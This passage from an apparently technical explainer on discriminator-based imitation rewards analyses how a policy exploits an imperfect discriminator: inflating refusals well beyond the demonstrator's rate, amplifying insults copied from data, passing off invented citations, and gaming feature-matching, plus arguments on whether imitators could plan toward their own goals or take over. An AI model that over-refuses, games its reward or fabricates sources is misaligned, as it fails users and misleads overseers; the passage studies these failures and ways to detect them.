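This remedy can improve answers, but it no longer keeps the model close to the demonstrations. An ideal discriminator of this kind estimates $\ln(\pi_{\text{SFT}}/\pi_0)$, where $\pi_0$ is the original model. Suppose the original model refuses a certain request 20% of the time, and the SFT model refuses it 60% of the time, as often as the demonstrator. A refusal scores $\ln 3$, or 1.10, and any other answer scores $\ln 0.5$, or −0.69. Choosing answers by this score pushes refusals well above 60%, because the score favors whatever SFT made more common, even after the model matches the demonstrator's rate.

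### Faults in the demonstrations

Even a perfect discriminator rewards a policy for copying the faults in its data. Suppose 2% of the human replies in a dataset contain an insult, and the policy writes insults in 0.5% of its replies. An ideal discriminator gives an insulting reply a score of $0.02/(0.02+0.005)$, or 0.8, and any other reply about 0.5. With $D$ as the reward, training therefore makes insults more common until they reach 2%. Eliminating them would require another part of the reward to subtract about 0.5 for each insulting reply. A KL penalty towards a reference model with the same fault penalizes their removal less, because a policy that never insults anyone has a divergence of only 0.02 nats from that model.

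Designers can filter the demonstrations, as Khalifa and colleagues did with hacked tests, or add a reward for what the data lack. *Imitation Is Not Enough*, from the self-driving company Waymo, takes the second approach with a policy trained on more than 100,000 miles of urban driving. Imitation alone often failed to account for safety, and adding simple rewards made the policy substantially safer and more reliable.

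### Useful behaviour that no human showed

In *Against mimicry*, an early post on the website Arbital, Paul Christiano considers a robot that learns to stack blocks from a person. The person succeeds 95% of the time, in about three seconds, and otherwise the pile collapses. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can fail almost exactly as the person does. By many measures, the robot therefore imitates the person best by failing every time.

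An ideal discriminator and a KL penalty both penalize slow stacking more than a collapse. The discriminator gives slow stacking a score of zero because no person does it. It gives a collapse a score of $0.05/(0.05+1)$, or about 0.05, even if the robot fails every time. The KL divergence from the robot's behaviour to the person's is 3.0 nats if the robot always fails and infinite if it stacks slowly.

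A task reward can correct this, depending on how designers combine it with the discriminator's reward. If a successful stack earns a task reward of 1, adding the two rewards gives slow stacking 1 and a collapse 0.05. Multiplying them, as VARL does, gives both zero. Multiplication worked better against edited tests, but here it would cancel the reward for a useful new method. Designers could also hide the stacking time from the discriminator so that it treats slow and fast stacking alike.

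Christiano concludes that imitation can't guarantee an agent that "never does anything you wouldn't do", and that such a guarantee would be undesirable anyway. An alternative is to maximise a reward, either for outcomes or for how well a rater thinks the actions reproduce the intended behaviour. Christiano considers this sensible but still wants to avoid some of the risks of maximisation.

*Mimicry and meeting halfway*, another of Christiano's posts, therefore changes what the human does. It describes a game in which Eva, a discriminator, guesses whether an output came from Hugh, a human, or Arthur, an AI system. Arthur tries to pass for Hugh, and Hugh tries to pass for Arthur as far as he can while still completing the task. In the block example, Hugh would learn to stack slowly, which gives Arthur a successful method to copy.

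Arthur never receives a reward for the outcome, so Christiano thinks Arthur is much less likely to find a harmful way to achieve it. However, the game works only if Hugh and Arthur can do the task in ways that Eva can't tell apart. If Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, they have no common way to move. Hugh also needs to understand what Eva responds to, through trial and error, explanations or a model simple enough to read. The procedure also takes a lot of human work.

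A later proposal, *Rényi divergence as a secondary objective*, combines imitation with maximising a score. It discourages the policy from making any action much more likely than it is under an estimate of human behaviour. This limits extreme choices, but it also discourages slow stacking if the estimate gives slow stacking almost no probability.

### Differences the discriminator can't detect

A discriminator doesn't need to be able to do a task, because checking an answer is often easier than producing one. *Safe training procedures for human-imitators*, also on Arbital, gives the example of a Sudoku that people always solve and the imitator can't. A discriminator can check the completed grid and recognise the imitator by its errors.

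Other differences are harder to check. A discriminator that can't look up references may be unable to tell a correctly formatted citation of an invented study from a real one. It then gives an essay with the invented citation the same score as one with a real citation, even if people almost never invent references. Christiano's scheme has a similar limit, since Eva deters catastrophic actions only if she can recognise their consequences.

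A discriminator's form can also prevent it from detecting a difference that its inputs contain. PARED's discriminator is a logistic model that uses the features, their squares and their pairwise products. It can't tell the policy's answers from human ones once the averages of all these terms match. In the earlier example, half of human answers have 10 words and half have 30. A policy could match both the average length and the average squared length by writing 20 words five ninths of the time, 5 words two ninths of the time and 35 words two ninths of the time, even though none of its answers would have a human length.

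### Human-like behaviour that is unsafe

A policy that matched people in every respect would share their errors, and some researchers think imitation itself could be dangerous. *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* argues that people reach decisions partly by planning, so a model that predicts those decisions well may learn to plan too, and might then plan towards goals of its own.

*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) examines six arguments that an advanced imitator of humans could cause human extinction, and argues that each one fails. Cohen and Hutter point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, so predicting that a person would do so would be a very basic mistake. Their argument is about models trained only to imitate. Adding a task reward gives a policy an incentive to depart from what people do, and the theorem by Cohen,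 Bengio and colleagues above shows that a small KL divergence from an imitator may not prevent this.

### Checking for exploitation

If the discriminator scores everything near 0.5 during training, the policy may match the demonstrations, or the discriminator may be missing a difference. Designers can check by training a new classifier, preferably with different inputs, and testing it on demonstrations and outputs that neither classifier was trained on. If the new classifier can tell them apart, a difference remains, though not necessarily a harmful one.

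Held-out demonstrations can also be used to test the original discriminator. Żołna and colleagues collected 25 extra demonstrations for the task with distracting blocks. The ordinary discriminator had memorised its training demonstrations, so it scored them close to 1 but scored the new ones below 0.5, as if the policy had produced them. The discriminator trained to ignore early frames gave both groups similar scores. In the frozen PARED experiment, the warning sign was an AUC far below 50%, which meant that the discriminator usually scored the policy's answers higher than the real demonstrations.

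The next step is to find which features most affect the scores. In PARED's frozen discriminator for adults, the coefficients were 2.57 on length and 2.75 on its square, with length in units of 2,048 tokens. Going from 574 to 1,480 tokens therefore multiplied the predicted odds of being a demonstration by about ten, before counting interactions with other features. For networks that read images, designers can map which pixels most affect the score. Peng and colleagues found that these pixels formed coherent patches around the character with the bottleneck and a less structured pattern without it. Designers can also change one property, for example by padding an answer with filler, and see whether the score changes.

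People should also read the highest-scoring outputs, because training makes outputs like these more common and a small random sample may not include them. This is how Liu and colleagues found the invented "platform policy".

Finally, designers need a gold reward that plays no part in training the discriminator. This can reveal a loss of quality, as the separate judge did for PARED's overlong answers, but it may not reveal drift. When the researchers kept updating PARED's discriminator, the judge's win rate for the policy rose from 79.0% after SFT to 85.8%, and the AUC stayed close to chance (52% early on and 54% near the end). Over the same period, the answers became less like the demonstrations. The distance between the policy's features and those of the demonstrations, measured directly, roughly tripled from 0.0075 to 0.0236.
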